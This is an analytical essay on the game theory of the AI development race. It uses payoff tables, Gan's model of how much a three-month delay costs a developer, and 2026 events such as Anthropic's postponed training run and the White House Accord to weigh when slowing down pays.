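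| Probability of disaster | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Equilibria | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 0 | −1.8 | −11.6 | Both race | Pausing never pays |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Both race | Pausing never pays |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Turning point | 100% |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Both race or both pause | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | −45 | −50 | Both race or both pause | 11% |

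The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 10% and a stag hunt when it is higher. This turning point depends only on how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the turning point would be 1%. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly".

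The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the probability of disaster is "well north of 50%". He said a state that has paused can't retaliate if its rival secretly builds a superintelligence that stays under control. In the post's model, the turning point is as high as 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Fear of losing can never turn the model's stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that races alone doesn't lose to its rival.

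That is correct, but the fear of losing still affects how much trust a state needs. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, the turning point would stay at 10%. But at a 20% risk of disaster, a state would have to be 62% sure its rival would pause, instead of 44%. Secret development makes that confidence harder to reach. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, thinks an agreement would be unstable because either side could break out of it too easily.

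A mutual pause also requires both governments to see the game as a stag hunt. Suppose one puts the probability of disaster at 5% and the other at 20%. The first races whatever its rival does. If the second knows this, it expects a payoff of −18 from racing and −26 from pausing, so it races too.

People disagree about how China ranks the outcomes. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues in an opinion paper that China is behind in several areas and benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. If so, China would rather race alone than have both countries pause, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

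### Adding a middle speed

These models allow only two speeds, so none can have an interior equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, could be rational in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone".

Their payoff formula can be extended to test this. Suppose two equal states can also choose a safety level of 0.95, which means a 5% risk of disaster if they win. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 2.5, the payoffs, multiplied by 100, are:

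| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival at middle speed | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | 30 | −12 |
| Middle speed | 51 | 35 | −5 |
| Race | 39 | 31 | 5 |

If the two states can only race or pause, the game is a stag hunt, and both can safely agree to pause. If they can also go at a middle speed, a state whose rival pauses does best at that speed, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% at a small risk. An agreement to pause would then deter a state from racing outright but not from going at the middle speed, so both pausing is no longer an equilibrium. In the remaining equilibria, both states go at the middle speed or both race.

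If the states could choose any safety level from 0.85 to 1, the formula would give just one equilibrium for each value of C. When C is 2.5, even the middle speed wouldn't last, because each state would gain by going slightly faster than the other, until both were racing. When C is between 3.25 and 4, both would settle on a safety level between racing and pausing, such as 0.95 when C is 3.75. Above 4, both would pause.

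The states also no longer need to trust each other. With only two speeds, equal states could end up either pausing or racing whenever C was between 1.6 and 8.9, because a state facing a racing rival could make its AI safer only by giving up most of its chance of winning. With a full range of speeds, it can slow down slightly, which lowers its chance of winning only a little and makes its AI safer if it wins. This is worthwhile once C exceeds 3.25, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both states to race.

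This escape from the race works only if a state can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. That is possible in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the risk depends on how careful the winner was. Since slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger in Polborn's model, it is still an equilibrium for both states to race, however many speeds they can choose from.

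## How far a single developer should push

A company that could train its next model now or in three months has to decide whether waiting is worth it. If it waits, it loses some absolute value, because its users go longer without a better system, and some positional value, because its rivals gain ground. In return, it may lower the risk of disaster and save money. The decision also depends heavily on whether its rivals slow down.

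### What a three-month delay costs

Gan's model measures most of these effects on one scale, because a disaster destroys everything the developers stand to gain. Suppose three developers are tied, and each has a business worth 100 whoever wins the race. The winner also gets a prize of 300. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. Gan chose these proportions as illustrations, not as estimates for real companies.

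If one developer delays by three months and the others carry on, its odds against each of them fall to e^(−0.225), or 0.7985 to 1. Its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 0.7985/2.7985, or 28.5%. Leaving disaster aside, its expected payoff without the delay is 200, its business plus a third of the prize. The delay reduces that by 7.2%, to 185.6. Discounting at 0.25% a month raises the loss to 7.9%.

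The delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of avoiding disaster enough to make up for this loss. Cumulative hazard, the total danger that builds up over the race, has to fall by at least 0.082. A 75% probability of disaster, as in Gan's main example, would have to fall to about 72.9%, and a 25% probability to 18.6%. If the probability is below 7.9%, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the danger completely.

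In Gan's main example, a developer that delays alone ends up slightly worse off. It can finish three months later by cutting capability research from 50% of its computing power to about 30%. Gan's formulas imply that this lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.077, which doesn't quite make up for losing ground to its rivals, so its expected payoff falls by about 0.5%. If all three developers delayed by three months, cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.23 and none would lose ground, so each developer's expected payoff would rise by about 25%.

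The answer for a developer acting alone depends heavily on decisiveness:

| Effect of a month's lead on the odds | Chance of winning after the delay | Expected payoff lost | Fall in cumulative hazard needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 0.7% | 0.007 |
| × 1.04 | 30.9% | 4.4% | 0.045 |
| × 1.08 (Gan's example) | 28.5% | 7.9% | 0.082 |
| × 1.16 | 24.2% | 14.4% | 0.155 |
| × 1.35 | 16.9% | 25.2% | 0.291 |
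| First to finish always wins | 0% | 50% | 0.70 |

A developer that expects the first to finish to take the whole prize should wait only if the danger is enormous, but if it expects customers to keep switching between similar models, a much smaller gain in safety is enough to justify waiting.

A lead makes little difference in Gan's example. A developer six months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other needs a fall of 0.081, compared with 0.082 without the lead. But if each month multiplies the odds by 1.35, a developer a year ahead needs a fall of only 0.061, compared with 0.291 without the lead, because it would still have an 88% chance of winning after the delay.

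Gan leaves out research costs and what developers earn from customers during the race. Suppose a three-month delay to the new model would lose a developer sales worth 2% of its expected payoff, whatever its rivals offered. The fall in hazard needed to justify the delay would then rise from 0.082 to about 0.10. If the delay instead saved the same amount in research costs, the fall needed would be only about 0.06.

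### Do rivals slow down too?

If each rival responded to the three-month delay by delaying one month, the first developer would end up only two months behind, and the rivals' delays would also reduce the danger. In Gan's example, the first developer's expected payoff would rise by about 8% instead of falling by 0.5%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give some reason to expect such a response. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The same result appears in the earlier example based on their model, where a firm's chance of reaching AGI first is proportional to its spending on speed. With two firms, each spends 25% of its resources on speed and expects a payoff of 25. If one commits to 15%, the other's best response is about 21%, partly because it is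 now more likely to win and so more likely to cause the disaster itself. The risk of disaster falls from 25% to 18.5%.

The firm that commits then expects 26.1, and its rival expects 36.8. Both gain, but the rival gains about ten times as much, so each would prefer the other to commit first. The promise must also be credible, because if the rival didn't believe it and stayed at 25%, the committed firm would expect only 21.3.

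Gan finds that when one developer slows down, its rivals may speed up. If one of N evenly matched developers slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times that business, and with five, more than 15 times.

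If one of five evenly matched developers slows down, the others have one reason to speed up and one to slow down. Each one's chance of winning moves closer to one half, where extra speed changes that chance most. But each also expects a larger payoff and has more to lose from a disaster. The larger the prize, the more the second effect matters. In Gan's example, the prize is worth exactly three times the business, so the two effects cancel out and rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

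When one developer holds back a lot, the other two respond, but only slightly. Gan compares one developer's restraint with a rule that holds all three to the same share of computing power for capability research. Without restraint, each developer uses 50% of its computing power for this research, and the probability of disaster is 75%.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of disaster, one restrained | Probability of disaster, common rule |
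|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One developer's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule does. Most of this effect comes from the developer's own research, which accounts for a third of the hazard. Even if its rivals had stayed at 50% when it went down to 0.06%, the probability of disaster would have fallen to about 61%.

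At 0.06%, the restrained developer would finish about four years after its rivals and have about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, while each rival's would more than double. If all three kept to 0.06%, each one's expected payoff would be more than three times what it is from racing, but each would then gain by speeding up. In Gan's model, developers choose their speed only once. If they could watch one another and respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint might last.

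### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, took up the call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

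Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. We can't tell from the laboratories' agreement whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games all the players would rather slow down together than race each other.

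In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its six signatories agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to on 3 December, including the end of the year for hiring an auditor and the end of January for the first committee meetings. None of the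 deadlines concerns the speed of development.

Gan argues that even making these commitments compulsory wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would have as much to gain from speed as before. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. If developers kept to their old speed, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 63%, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

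### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic also announced that it had voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

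In Gan's example, falling six weeks behind would cut a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31% and its expected payoff by nearly 4%. Anthropic probably gave up less than six weeks of progress, because smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also used the time to make its models harder to steal, which protects its lead as well as the public. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the company is putting safety ahead of profit, but it shows that a leading developer can stop short of its limit.

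The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it is improving itself. Six 14-day waits total only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for each model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan.

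Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, and it is too early to tell whether rivals will follow. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but that was before the announcement.

### Losing to a less careful rival

A careful developer that slows down may make a disaster more likely by letting a careless rival win. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and each of its two rivals has a 40% chance. With Gan's odds, a three-month delay shifts nearly five percentage points of the chance of winning from the careful developer to its rivals. The delay lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the careful developer's own risk from 20% to below about 16.6%.

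In a more decisive race, the careful developer has a much stronger case for keeping up. If each month of lead multiplied the odds of winning by 1.35, the delay would have to cut the developer's own risk from 20% to about 0.5% to be worthwhile. But every developer may believe it is the careful one, and at least some of them would be wrong.

Amodei gives another reason to stay near the front. Anthropic tells recruits to let its competitors know which of its safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those competitors then take more interest in the practices. He admits that leading gives a company more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's speed leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because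 even Anthropic's practices are, in his view, inadequate.

The same worry applies to China if American companies slow down together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies held back their new models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

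The odds in Gan's model can be applied to a foreign rival, though the model doesn't include one. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind three level American ones. If all three Americans delay by three months and the Chinese developer doesn't slow down, its chance of winning rises from 17.5% to 21%. Each American developer then breaks even if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.027, compared with about 0.080 if it delayed alone. If each month of lead multiplied the odds by 1.35, however, the Chinese developer's chance would more than double, from 5% to 12%. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world might refuse to take that risk.

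### When profit and the public interest differ

A limit that covers every company might also protect those already at the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker that leading laboratories would write the rules and shut out competitors that can't afford large legal teams. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect existing companies.

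Developers can profit from a joint limit even when their technology is harmless. In the opening example with proportional shares, two developers would each keep 40 if both spent 10, but only 25 if both spent 25. Their customers would get worse systems at the lower spending. A company's support for a common limit is therefore poor evidence that the limit serves the public. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on superintelligence but also says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Gan suggests that competition authorities distinguish agreements on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output. Developers that cut research could use the spare computing power to serve more customers.

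In other cases, a developer that maximizes its profit will show too little restraint. Most of what it loses by delaying goes to its rivals, who become more likely to win the prize. In Gan's example, a three-month delay by one of the three developers raises their combined payoff if it lowers cumulative hazard by more than 0.002, but it raises that developer's own payoff only if it lowers the hazard by more than 0.082. This difference matters less to the public if the rivals are more dangerous.

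A developer's payoff also leaves out most of the harm a disaster would do. The developers in Gan's model already lose everything in a disaster, so they would make the same choice whether the disaster harmed a thousand people or a billion. Holding a company liable for the harm wouldn't help much if the damages far exceeded the company's value. Mowshowitz supports keeping liability but thinks it can't ensure safety by itself.

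The public also loses by waiting. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If only one developer delays, people can still use its rivals' systems, but a common delay makes everyone wait. In Gan's model, a common delay of three months removes about a sixth of the cumulative hazard. Suppose society loses 1% of what it stands to gain from AI for each month it waits. If a disaster would destroy only those gains, the delay is worthwhile when the probability of disaster at full speed is above about 16%. That threshold falls to about 1.6% if a disaster would also do harm worth ten times the gains.

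Even without a common rule, a developer that cares about other people can stop slightly short of the level that maximises its profit and lose very little. In Gan's example, a three-month delay by one developer lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to 73% and raises each rival's expected payoff by about 12%, while its own falls by only about 0.5%. The developer's loss grows quickly with longer delays, and cutting research to 0.06% would reduce its expected payoff by a fifth.
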